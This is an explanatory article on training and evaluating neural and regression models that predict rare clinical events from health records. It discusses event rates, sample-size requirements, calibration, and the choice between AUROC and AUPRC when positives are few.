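# Predicting rare clinical outcomes from health records: reliability and the choice of training loss

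## The models, the records and the outcomes

Clinical risk prediction estimates the probability that a patient will have a particular event, such as death, sepsis, intubation or a suicide attempt, from information the hospital already has. For decades clinicians did this with scores they could add up by hand, such as the Simplified Acute Physiology Score of 1984. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on electronic health records, the databases in which hospitals keep diagnoses, test results and treatments. Most of the events worth predicting are rare. If a hospital has records of 10,000 admissions and 100 of them ended in the event, those 100 are the positives and the other 9,900 are the negatives. The event rate, also called the prevalence, is 1%.

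A network learns from such records by adjusting its weights to lower the training loss, which measures how far its predictions are from what happened. The loss can be defined in more than one way, and with few positives the choice affects how reliable the model is. "Reliable" can mean three things here. It can mean that patients who have the event mostly get higher scores than those who do not (discrimination), that most alerts are for patients who are heading for the event (precision), or that the stated risks are correct, so that about one in ten of the patients given a 10% risk has the event (calibration).

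### What a record holds

A health record lists what happened to a patient and when. Many entries are codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, drawn from large vocabularies. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama et al., 2025) reports more than 15,000 distinct diagnosis codes in one research database. Other entries are numbers, such as a blood pressure or a potassium level. Entries are irregularly spaced in time. One patient may have three visits in a week and another two in three years, and this spacing gives some indication of how fast a disease is progressing.

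Intensive care produces much denser records, which is one reason so much of the research uses them. Three public databases appear often in this work. MIMIC comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and its most common versions are MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. eICU covers more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care at over 200 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. HiRID holds more than 33,000 admissions to the intensive care department of the University Hospital in Bern, and has the finest time resolution of the three. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) describes bedside monitors that record most vital signs every two minutes, while laboratory results arrive every couple of hours at best.

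Most of the cells in any table of variables against time are empty, and the pattern of empty cells is informative because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. For this reason, Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, gave their eICU models the number of laboratory tests in the first 24 hours as an input.

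Researchers usually prepare such a record for a network by converting it to regular time steps. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, did this for 42,276 stays in MIMIC-III, and many later studies reuse their procedure. They kept 17 variables and divided each stay into hours. Where an hour had several measurements of a variable, they took the last. Where it had none, they carried the previous value forward, or used a preset normal value if there was no previous one. A second set of inputs, the mask, marks which values were measured and which were filled in. After rescaling, each hour is a list of 76 numbers, and a patient's first 48 hours are a sequence of 48 lists. They labelled each sequence 1 if the patient died in hospital and 0 if not.

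The alternative is to keep the record as a sequence of events, each with its time, code and value, without filling in missing values. This suits records that span years, because an hourly grid would be almost entirely blank.

### From the sequence to a risk

The common architectures for these data differ in how they condense the sequence, but they finish in the same way. The network outputs one number $z$, the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

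$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A recurrent network processes the sequence one hour at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarizes the sequence so far, and updates it each hour using the new measurements. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a separate memory cell, which makes it easier to keep information over many steps. The cell's update is $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, where $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate new content, $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are values between 0 and 1 that set how much old content stays and how much new content enters. A third gate controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. The logit is a weighted sum of the final hidden state plus a constant. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler version with two gates and no separate cell. Of the 84 studies in the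 review by Hama and colleagues, which covers work up to May 2023, 47 used recurrent networks or their derivatives and 22 used transformers.

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) introduces a recurrent model meant to let a clinician trace a prediction back to particular entries in the record. The model represents each visit $j$ as a vector of zeros and ones, with one position for each possible code, and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a shorter vector $v_j$. Two recurrent networks then run through the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a single weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit, and these weights sum to 1. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$ that scales the individual coordinates of $v_j$. The patient summary is $\sum_j \alpha_j \beta_j \odot v_j$, and the logit is a weighted sum of its coordinates. With $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ held fixed, the logit is a sum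 of contributions from each code at each visit, so one can calculate how much each code added. On records of 263,683 patients from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, RETAIN predicted heart failure about as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network.

A transformer processes the whole sequence at once. Each event becomes a token, and each token starts as a vector. In BEHRT, an early transformer for health records, that vector is the sum of learned vectors for the code, the patient's age, the visit segment and the position (*Deep Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty Estimation in Electronic Health Records*, 2020). BEHRT also puts an artificial token at the start of the sequence and separators between visits (*ExBEHRT*, 2023). The attention layers then update each token's vector with a weighted average of the others, so the vector for a creatinine result can be different after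 a diagnosis of kidney disease. The model typically computes the logit from the start token's final vector.

In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) fit numbers into this scheme by sorting each laboratory value into one of ten percentile bins. They encode each event's position as the number of days since the first event. They cap the sequence at 512 tokens or five years and drop the earliest events beyond that. They first pretrain the network to predict hidden codes, using a database of 75 million patients, and then train it on the outcome of interest.

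The choice among these architectures seems to matter less than one might expect. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) compares an LSTM, RETAIN and a transformer on the same hourly grid from MIMIC-IV, with death in intensive care as the outcome. Their AUROCs (the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative) were 0.79, 0.79 and 0.81. A pretrained network that took the event stream instead reached 0.86, but the comparison is not clean, because the grid models lacked the sparsest variables and the event-stream model had been pretrained on 2.57 million records from elsewhere. In HiRID, Yèche and colleagues found that boosted decision trees predicted circulatory failure better than any of their four deep networks. Boosted trees also output a logit, so most of what is true of the loss for networks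 also applies to them.

Some recent models estimate the risk of an outcome by generating possible futures for the patient, one event at a time, and counting how often the outcome occurs, rather than by outputting a single logit for it. An event with a 1% risk appears on average once in a hundred simulated futures, so a small number of simulations gives a very rough estimate. *EveryQuery* (2026) describes a model that instead predicts a specified outcome directly, and its advantage over a simulation-based model was largest for the rarest outcomes.

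### Cross-entropy for one patient

The standard training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a patient with label $y$ (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative) and predicted risk $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,p) = -\left[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Only one of the two terms counts for each label, because the other is multiplied by zero. If the network outputs a logit of −2 for a patient, the sigmoid converts it to a risk of 0.119. The loss is then −ln 0.119, or 2.13, if the patient dies and −ln 0.881, or 0.13, if the patient survives. A logit of −4.6 gives a risk of 0.01, with a loss of 4.61 for a death and 0.01 for survival. A confident prediction of low risk therefore adds very little loss when it is right and a lot when it is wrong, and the loss for a death grows without limit as the predicted risk approaches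 zero. Training lowers the average loss over all the labels in the data.

### One label per patient, or one per time point

A label can describe a whole stay or a single hour within it. To predict death in hospital, Harutyunyan and colleagues used one label per stay and made the prediction after 48 hours. Of 21,139 stays, 2,797 ended in death, an event rate of 13.2%. An early-warning system has to make repeated predictions, so they also labelled every hour from the fourth onwards by whether the patient died within the next 24 hours, an outcome they call decompensation. This label was positive for 70,696 of 3,431,622 hours, or 2.1%.

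Most of that drop is arithmetic. Imagine 100 patients who each stay five days, 13 of whom die at the end. Every patient contributes about 116 labelled hours. Those who die contribute 24 positive hours each and some 92 negative ones, and the survivors contribute nothing but negatives. That makes 312 positives in 11,600 hours, or 2.7%, from a group in which 13% died. (The real figures also differ because the hourly task includes stays shorter than 48 hours.)

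HiRID shows the same pattern at a finer time resolution. Yèche and colleagues label a stable patient every five minutes by whether circulatory failure begins in the next 12 hours. About 25.6% of patients have circulatory failure at some point, but only 4.3% of the 14.12 million time points are positive in the labels used for training. (The paper's appendix gives 1.4% for the pre-processed data.) Positive time points are not always rare, though. Respiratory failure, under the paper's broad definition, affects 83% of patients and makes 38.3% of time points positive.

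Positive time-point labels are far from independent, so a dataset with a huge number of them may cover rather few patients. One onset of circulatory failure can generate up to 144 positive labels in a row, five minutes apart, with nearly identical inputs. In MIMIC-III, each death accounts for at most 24 positive hours, so the 70,696 positive hours could come from fewer than 3,000 patients. Separate events also cluster within patients. The original HiRID early-warning study, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), found 45,886 episodes in 11,046 patients, about four each.

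Outpatient data have the same problem. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. In their development data, 2,318 of 9.6 million visits (24 per 100,000) were positive, and one suicide could make several visits positive. They therefore split the data by person, so that no one's visits appeared in both the training and test sets, and resampled whole persons to compute confidence intervals. If they had split by visit, a model could have scored well partly by matching test visits to people in its training data.

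### How rare the outcomes are

Rates are often even lower outside intensive care. *Predicting Postoperative Mortality With Deep Neural Networks and Natural Language Processing* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied 121,313 surgical patients at one hospital in Taiwan, of whom 1,562 (1.3%) died within 30 days. The deaths include patients who left in a critical condition to die at home. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) uses American mental health records with 149 predictors, and fewer than 1% of the cases are suicide attempts.

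| Outcome | Records | Event rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 24 hours, one label per hour | MIMIC-III | 2.1% | Harutyunyan and colleagues |
| Circulatory failure within 12 hours, one label per 5 minutes | HiRID | 4.3% | Yèche and colleagues |
| Death in hospital after admission to intensive care | eICU, all diagnoses | 8.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| The same, after coronary bypass surgery | eICU, one diagnosis group | 1.7% | Xu and colleagues |
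| Death in hospital within 30 days of surgery | One hospital in Taiwan | 1.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Suicide attempt | Mental Health Research Network | 0.92% | *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* |

These rates depend partly on how researchers define the task. In HiRID as a whole, 2,062 of 33,905 patients died, or 6.1%. The benchmark's mortality task has a rate of 8.4% because it makes its prediction at 24 hours and so excludes the majority of patients, who were no longer in intensive care by then. Restricting the task to one diagnosis can change the rate much more. In eICU, Xu and colleagues found that 22.1% of patients admitted after cardiac arrest died, against 1.7% of those admitted after bypass surgery. The bypass group had 2,551 patients but only 43 deaths. Xu and colleagues dropped diabetic ketoacidosis (14 deaths among 1,910 patients) and overdose (17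 among 2,225) from the analysis because there were too few deaths.

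## How many positives are enough

The bypass patients in eICU have both a low event rate and few positives. These often occur together, but the suicide data of Coley and colleagues had a far lower event rate and still included over 2,000 positive visits. The distinction matters because collecting more patients increases the number of positives without changing the event rate.

### Event rate against number of positives

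Minus, Coley and colleagues separated the two by simulation in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*. They started from 3,081,420 real patients with one mental health visit each and 149 predictors. They fitted models to these data and used them to generate artificial suicide attempts at the real rate of 0.92%, half that rate and double that rate. They then drew training sets of 5,000 to 1 million patients and trained three kinds of model: logistic regression, ridge regression (logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and random forests (averages of many decision trees). They measured each model's true performance on a further 1.6 million simulated patients and ran every setting 2,500 times.

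Because sample size and event rate varied separately, some settings have the same number of positives at different rates:

| Positives in training | Patients | Event rate | AUROC, logistic | AUROC, ridge | Precision in the top 5%, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 10,000 | 0.46% | 0.565 | 0.823 | 4.4% |
| 46 | 5,000 | 0.92% | 0.571 | 0.813 | 7.8% |
| 92 | 10,000 | 0.92% | 0.669 | 0.819 | 8.0% |
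| 92 | 5,000 | 1.84% | 0.656 | 0.807 | 13.6% |
| 919 | 100,000 | 0.92% | 0.846 | 0.834 | 8.5% |
| 919 | 50,000 | 1.84% | 0.835 | 0.824 | 14.6% |

AUROC is nearly the same within each pair, although the event rate doubles. When the sample is fixed at 10,000, the AUROC of logistic regression rises from 0.57 to 0.75 as the event rate goes from 0.46% to 1.84%, because the number of positives rises from 46 to 184. Precision depends mostly on the event rate, and multiplying the number of patients by ten adds about half a percentage point at an event rate of 0.92%.

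The number of positives also determines how well we can measure performance. For random forests that flag the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risks, the 95% interval for recall was about 0.32 wide with 46 positives and 0.21 wide with 92, at either event rate. With fewer than about 1,000 positives, cross-validation (testing on each part of the data in turn, after training on the rest) gave biased estimates of AUROC, and the usual confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. Minus and colleagues found that specificity, the share of negatives without an alert, depends on the number of negatives, so measuring it is rarely a problem when outcomes are rare. Accuracy, F1 and the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted risks) depend partly on the event rate.

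The figure of 1,000 may not generalize, because the simulation did not vary how strongly the predictors relate to the outcome. With strong predictors, fewer positives might be enough. The figure also applies more to measuring a model's performance than to training it. Ridge regression trained on 92 positives came within 0.02 of the AUROC it reached with 9,181, while plain logistic regression did badly because it had more coefficients than positives. Ridge regression may do worse on real patients, since the artificial outcomes came from models of the same three kinds.

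### A hospital with 100 positives

Suppose the hospital with 10,000 admissions and 100 positives wants to train a network. A common split puts 70% of admissions in a training set, 15% in a validation set for choosing settings and 15% in a test set. If the split keeps the event rate equal in all three sets, there are 70 positives for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. If the hospital splits purely at random, the test set will usually have between 8 and 22 positives.

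Now suppose the model gets an AUROC of 0.80 on the test set. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives:

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ approximates the probability that two random positives both score above the same negative, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the probability that one positive scores above two random negatives. With $A = 0.80$, they are 0.667 and 0.711. For 15 positives and 1,485 negatives, the standard error is 0.069, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.94, which includes both mediocre and excellent performance.

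Adding more negatives would not help, since the standard error is still 0.069 with 14,850 negatives and the same 15 positives. When negatives are plentiful, the variance formula reduces to roughly $(Q_2-A^2)/n_1$, which depends on the number of positives but not the number of negatives. With 150 positives and 14,850 negatives, the standard error falls to 0.022.

Recall is also imprecise with so few positives. If the model flags 12 of the 15 positives, its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 93%. Flagging one more or one fewer would change its recall by nearly seven percentage points.

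This makes it hard to choose a training loss by experiment. Two models tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between their AUROCs is more certain than either AUROC alone. But even if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, so an improvement of 0.02 from a new loss would be too small to distinguish from chance. The hospital would have the same problem with the 15 positives in the validation set it uses to choose the loss.

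Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, advise against splitting the data and recommend training on all of it and estimating performance by resampling. If all 100 positives contribute to the test through cross-validation, the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.027. This is a little optimistic because the formula ignores differences between the models trained during cross-validation. Testing on data from another hospital may not solve the problem either. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers.

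### Minimum sizes for regression models and for networks

The old rule of thumb for regression models is ten positives per predictor parameter. A parameter is a coefficient in the equation, so a predictor with three categories counts as two. The rule came from simulations in the 1990s that looked more at errors in the coefficients than at errors in the predicted risks, and later proposals range from fewer than 10 to 50. Riley and colleagues replace it with four calculations and take the largest answer. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sample should be large enough to

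1. estimate the overall event rate to within 0.05, which takes 139 patients at a rate of 10%;
2. keep the average error in individual risks small, which takes 461 patients for 10 parameters, an event rate of 30% and an average error of 0.05;
3. limit overfitting, so that the coefficients need shrinking by no more than 10%;
4. keep the fit on the training data close to the fit on new patients.

The first two tolerances suit common outcomes. At an event rate of 1%, the first calculation gives a sample size of 16, which would most likely include no positives. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points requires about 9,500 patients.

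The third calculation usually gives the largest number. Its formula, as it appears in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, is

$$N = \frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln(1-R^2/S)}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters considered, $S$ is 0.9 for a shrinkage of 10%, and $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much the predictors improve the fit. For 20 parameters and an $R^2$ of 0.1 the answer is 1,698 patients. With a rare outcome, however, $R^2$ cannot be anywhere near 1. Riley and colleagues give its maximum as 0.48 at an event rate of 10% and 0.11 at 1%.

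For the hospital with 100 positives, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.014 if scores are normally distributed among positives and among negatives. The formula then requires about 640 patients, or 6.4 positives, per parameter. All 10,000 admissions are enough for a regression with about 15 parameters, and the 7,000 in the training set are enough for about 11. An LSTM with only 16 hidden units that takes the 76 hourly inputs of the MIMIC-III benchmark has nearly 6,000 weights, which would require almost 4 million patients by the same formula. However, the formula does not really apply to such a network. It is for a regression whose coefficients are estimated freely, whereas early stopping and penalties limit how freely a network's weights are fitted.

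Nobody seems to have an equivalent formula for networks. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, review the alternatives, most of which rely on simulation. Their software, *pmsims*, generates artificial datasets of different sizes, trains the chosen model repeatedly at each size and searches for the smallest size at which 80% of the trained models reach a performance target. This is stricter than requiring models to reach the target on average, as the formulas do. The stricter criterion matters especially for deep networks, because small changes in the training data can change them considerably.

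Estimates of the required sample size vary a lot between methods. In a case with 10 predictors, an event rate of 6.3% and an AUROC of 0.82, the estimates for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. *pmsims* estimated that 3,510 patients, or about 220 positives, would give an 80% probability of a calibration slope of at least 0.9. Across three cases, machine learning models needed on average five to ten times as much data as logistic regression, with estimates from 2,000 to tens of thousands of patients. In a regression, 100 positives can support 15 predictors. If that multiple held at a 1% event rate, a network using the same 15 predictors would need 500 to 1,000 positives. This extrapolation is rough, but it is of the same order as the 1,000 positives in the suicide-attempt simulation.

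A newer paper, *A Statistical Approach to Estimating Sample Size of Machine Learning Models* (2026), proposes one way around the lack of a formula for nonlinear models. It approximates the trained model with a piecewise linear network and applies the power calculations of linear regression to each piece. Repeated labels are a separate problem, and Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that even the latest simulation methods do not readily handle longitudinal data. There is therefore no accepted minimum for a sequential model with hourly labels. Counting patients who had the event makes more sense than counting positive hours.

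### Calibration against known true risks

A sample that meets these criteria can still produce a model that predicts the wrong risks. This is hard to check on real data, which show whether a patient had the event but not what the patient's risk was. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, avoided this problem by simulating patients with known risks. Ebrahim registered the protocol in October 2026, before the main run.

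Each patient had eight predictors, which determined the risk in one of four ways: a linear formula, a curved one, one with interactions and one with an asymmetric link between score and risk. Ebrahim combined these with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients, which makes 48 core settings. The true risks had an AUROC of about 0.80. No model received a correction for class imbalance.

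The study compared three tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with five established methods. These models are transformers pretrained on simulated tables. They take the hospital's table as a prompt and predict risks for new patients without further training. The reference method was FLIC, a form of logistic regression. It uses a penalty to stay stable when there are few positives, and a correction to make the average predicted risk equal the observed event rate.

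Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its average risk was within 0.01 of the true average, its calibration intercept within 0.1 of 0 and its slope within 0.1 of 1. At the 3% event rate the first tolerance was 0.003. These are the shares of development samples of 3,000 patients that produced such a model, with the range over the four kinds of outcome:

| Event rate | Expected positives | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
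|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90 | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 300 | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 900 | 75–83% | 29–39% |

At event rates of 3% and 10%, no model reached a share of 80% at any sample size. These samples of 3,000 all exceeded the minimum sizes from Riley and colleagues' formulas, which ranged from 323 to 1,845 patients. Ebrahim points out that those formulas aim for an expected slope of about 0.9, which is at the edge of the range the study accepted. Many samples of the minimum size will therefore produce slopes outside that range.

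Some of the failures at 3% are due only to chance variation in the number of positives. With 90 expected positives, the actual number typically varies by about 9, or 10%, between samples. A model that reproduces the observed event rate has the same error. For small risks, a 10% error is about 0.1 on the logit scale, which equals the whole tolerance for the intercept. About a third of samples would fail for this reason even if the model were otherwise perfect. Keeping this error within 10% in 95% of samples requires nearly 400 positives. The hospital with 100 positives can estimate its event rate only to within about 20%, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.2%, rather than the observed 1%.

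With very few positives, the risks were also too extreme. With 200 patients and a 3% rate, or about six positives, FLIC had a median slope of 0.53 for the linear outcome. With 200 patients and a 10% rate, it was between 0.72 and 0.75. The pretrained models helped here. TabPFN-3.5 had median slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 with 200 or 500 patients at 10%, so its risks were, if anything, slightly too moderate. In a second set of 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the foundation models had a clearly lower calibration error than FLIC in 25% to 38% of the designs and a clearly higher one in none. The gains came mostly in small samples with many predictors, which are closer to a small hospital's situation than the main design with its eight predictors.

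TabICLv2 did badly for a reason other than a shortage of positives, and adding patients did not fix it. By default it divides every logit by 0.9, which moves all its predicted risks further from 50%. At an event rate of 3% and 3,000 patients, its average predicted risk was about 2.4% instead of 3.0%. When Ebrahim removed the division at the 10% event rate, the share of calibrated models at 3,000 patients rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

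Ebrahim also tested logistic recalibration, which fits a new intercept and slope to the logits on a separate local sample, and measured the average gap between predicted and true risk along a smooth curve. With 500 local patients, recalibration cut this gap from 0.019 to 0.008 for FLIC in the setting with six positives. Where the original model was already reasonable, recalibration changed little or did harm. For models developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, it raised the gap by 0.004 to 0.011 for all but TabICLv2, where the increase was at most 0.005. With 100 local patients, recalibration made models developed on 500 patients worse throughout. The gap for TabPFN-3.5 at a 10% event rate rose from 0.015 to 0.035, as might be expected with about 10 positives among the 100 patients. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can follow any rising curve, did worst with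 both sample sizes.

The hospital with 100 positives has 15 of them in its validation set, as many as in a sample of 500 patients with a 3% event rate. These results suggest that 15 positives are enough to correct a model whose predicted risks are badly wrong, but quite possibly too few to improve one whose predicted risks are roughly right.

Predicted risks can become badly wrong when the population changes. Ebrahim checked this on real data, in an analysis labelled exploratory because parts of it departed from the registered plan. Models developed on sepsis records with a death rate of 4.9% had average gaps of 0.12 to 0.14 in another group where 19% died. Recalibrating on 500 patients from that group reduced the gaps to between 0.025 and 0.033, while using 100 patients helped less.

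All of these models are tabular, with each patient as one row rather than a sequence of events. For the only dataset of intensive care time series, Ebrahim reduced the first 48 hours to 27 summary values. A sequential network trained from scratch has to learn both which parts of the record matter and how they combine from the same positives, so it would probably need more positives. No comparable simulation with known true risks seems to exist for such networks.

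### Experiments that increase the imbalance

Some experiments vary the imbalance of a real dataset and measure how performance falls. Brima and Atemkeng (2025), in *Robustness and Scalability Of Machine Learning for Imbalanced Clinical Data*, did this with eICU and with about 425,000 emergency department stays from MIMIC-IV-ED. Their outcomes included discharge diagnosis, where the patient went next, and death. They varied the imbalance by setting a minimum number of patients per class (such as a diagnosis) and dropping the classes below it, so a lower minimum left rarer classes in the data.

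The study compared decision trees, random forests and XGBoost (boosted trees) with deep networks for tables, using several ways of weighting the classes and repeating each run ten times. Its main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the classes. F1 fell steadily as the imbalance grew, gradually for the tree models and generally more sharply for the deep networks. In the first version of the study, XGBoost ranked best on both datasets. The revised version added the networks TabPFN and TabICL, which ranked highest on MIMIC-IV-ED, while XGBoost remained best on eICU. The results therefore do not support a general rule that tree models perform better than networks on imbalanced data.

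They also cannot show whether the models did worse because of low event rates or because of small numbers. Lowering the minimum class size makes the smallest class rarer, gives it fewer examples and increases the number of classes at the same time. F1 cannot separate these effects, because precision falls with the event rate even when the model ranks patients equally well. In the suicide-attempt simulation, Minus and colleagues report that ridge regression trained on a million patients and flagging the top 5% had an F1 of 0.22 at an event rate of 1.84%, 0.15 at 0.92% and 0.09 at 0.46%, while AUROC rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to a million patients at the 0.92% rate only raised F1 from 0.135 to 0.147.

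An experiment could separate the effect of class imbalance from that of the number of positives by discarding negatives at random while keeping every positive, then discarding positives and negatives in equal proportion, and measuring AUROC and recall each time on a large test set. The comparison between model families in Brima and Atemkeng is more reliable, because all the models had the same classes and the same number of patients at each level of imbalance.

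## Measuring performance when the outcome is rare

In the suicide-attempt simulation, F1 fell as the event rate fell because it combines counts from both positives and negatives. Measures that use only the positives, or only the negatives, stay the same when the event rate changes.

### Precision at a fixed threshold

An alert system flags every patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Flagged patients are true positives (TP) if they have the event and false positives (FP) if they do not. The others are false negatives (FN) if they have the event and true negatives (TN) if they do not. Three measures follow from these counts:

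$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Suppose a model has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital with 10,000 admissions, 100 of them positive, it flags 80 positives and 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is 80/575, or 14%. If 10% of admissions were positive, the same model would flag 800 positives and 450 negatives, for a precision of 64%. If 0.1% were positive, it would flag eight positives and about 500 negatives, for a precision of 1.6%.

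| Event rate | Alerts per 10,000 | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alerts | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,250 | 64% | 0.71 | 93.5% | 90% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 575 | 14% | 0.24 | 94.9% | 99% | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 508 | 1.6% | 0.03 | 95.0% | 99.9% | 0.18 |

(The AUPRC column assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread among positives and among negatives. The AUROC is then 0.96 in every row.)

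Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is useless here. At a 1% event rate, a system that never alerts has an accuracy of 99%, which is higher than the model's. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event, has a similar weakness. The model's value is 99.8% at this event rate, but 99% of all patients do not have the event.

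### Converting precision to another event rate

A hospital that reads about a model's precision elsewhere can work out what to expect from its own patients. Let $o$ be the odds of the event, which are 1 to 99 at a 1% event rate. The ratio of false to true alerts is

$$\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1=\frac{FP}{TP}=\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{\text{recall}}\times\frac{1}{o}$$

The first factor depends only on the model's position on its ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) for every threshold. If the ROC curve and the position on it stay the same, moving to a hospital with odds $o'$ multiplies the whole expression by $r=o/o'$, the old odds divided by the new. Solving for precision gives

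$$\text{new precision}=\frac{1}{1+r\left(\dfrac{1}{\text{old precision}}-1\right)}$$

When the event rate drops from 10% to 1%, $r$ is (1/9)/(1/99), or 11. A precision of 64% gives 1/0.64 − 1 = 0.5625. Multiplying by 11 gives 6.19, so the new precision is 1/(1 + 6.19), or 14%, as in the table. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the formula behind this rule and remarks that it does not seem to be well known. In a test on artificial data, Williams used the formula to predict the precision-recall curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives from a curve for equal numbers of each. The prediction closely matched the actual curve.

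The rule can also correct results from studies that drop negatives from the test set. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision measured on such a test set is too high. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the model above would have a precision of 94%, but the correct figure at a 1% event rate is still 14%.

The rule holds only if the distribution of scores among positives is the same in both places, and likewise among negatives. This is doubtful when a model moves from a general ward to intensive care, where patients who survive are often nearly as ill as those who die. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) suggests plotting precision against the event rate to show where a model stops being practical. For half of its alerts to be right at a 0.1% event rate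 and 80% recall, a model would need a specificity of 99.92%.

### AUPRC in cohorts with different event rates

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold, and AUPRC is the area under it. Precision depends on the event rate, so AUPRC does too. In the table above, AUPRC falls from 0.81 to 0.18 as the event rate falls, although the model ranks patients equally well at every rate. Under the same assumption of normal scores, a much weaker model with an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUPRC of 0.36 at a 10% event rate, twice that of the stronger model at a 0.1% event rate.

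AUROC and AUPRC can also rank conditions differently in data from real patients. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained an LSTM on MIMIC-IV to recognize 25 conditions during a stay in intensive care. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which 8% of training patients had, the AUROC was 0.87 and the AUPRC was 0.46. For essential hypertension, which 44% had, the AUROC was only 0.59 but the AUPRC was 0.53. Someone comparing only the AUPRCs would conclude that the LSTM was better at recognizing hypertension than cerebrovascular disease.

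Dividing AUPRC by the event rate gives a random ranking a score of 1 at every event rate, but a useful model's score still depends on the event rate. The model in the table would score 8 at an event rate of 10%, 47 at 1% and 178 at 0.1%. It is better to convert the precision at each level of recall to a common event rate and then compute the area. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends plotting recall against 1 − precision at the event rate of the target population, and perhaps at several others.

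The left end of the precision-recall curve is also hard to interpret. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the curve can start at any precision between 0 and 1, depending on the event rate and on how the highest scores are distributed. In a small test set, that part of the curve depends on a few patients.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

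Many researchers nonetheless advise using AUPRC instead of AUROC when positives are rare. They often cite *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). It simulated five levels of performance, from random to perfect, on balanced and imbalanced data, and concluded that the precision-recall plot was more informative on the imbalanced data. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the advice, arguing that the abundant negatives may dominate AUROC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because even a small false positive rate can produce many false positives, like the 495 in the example above, when negatives are plentiful.

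Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, report that their network had similar AUROCs for edema (0.91) and effusion (0.89), but its AUPRC was 0.05 for edema and 0.39 for effusion. They take the low AUPRC as a sign that the network would be of little use for edema. They add that much of the ROC curve covers thresholds that would produce more false alerts than any hospital would accept.

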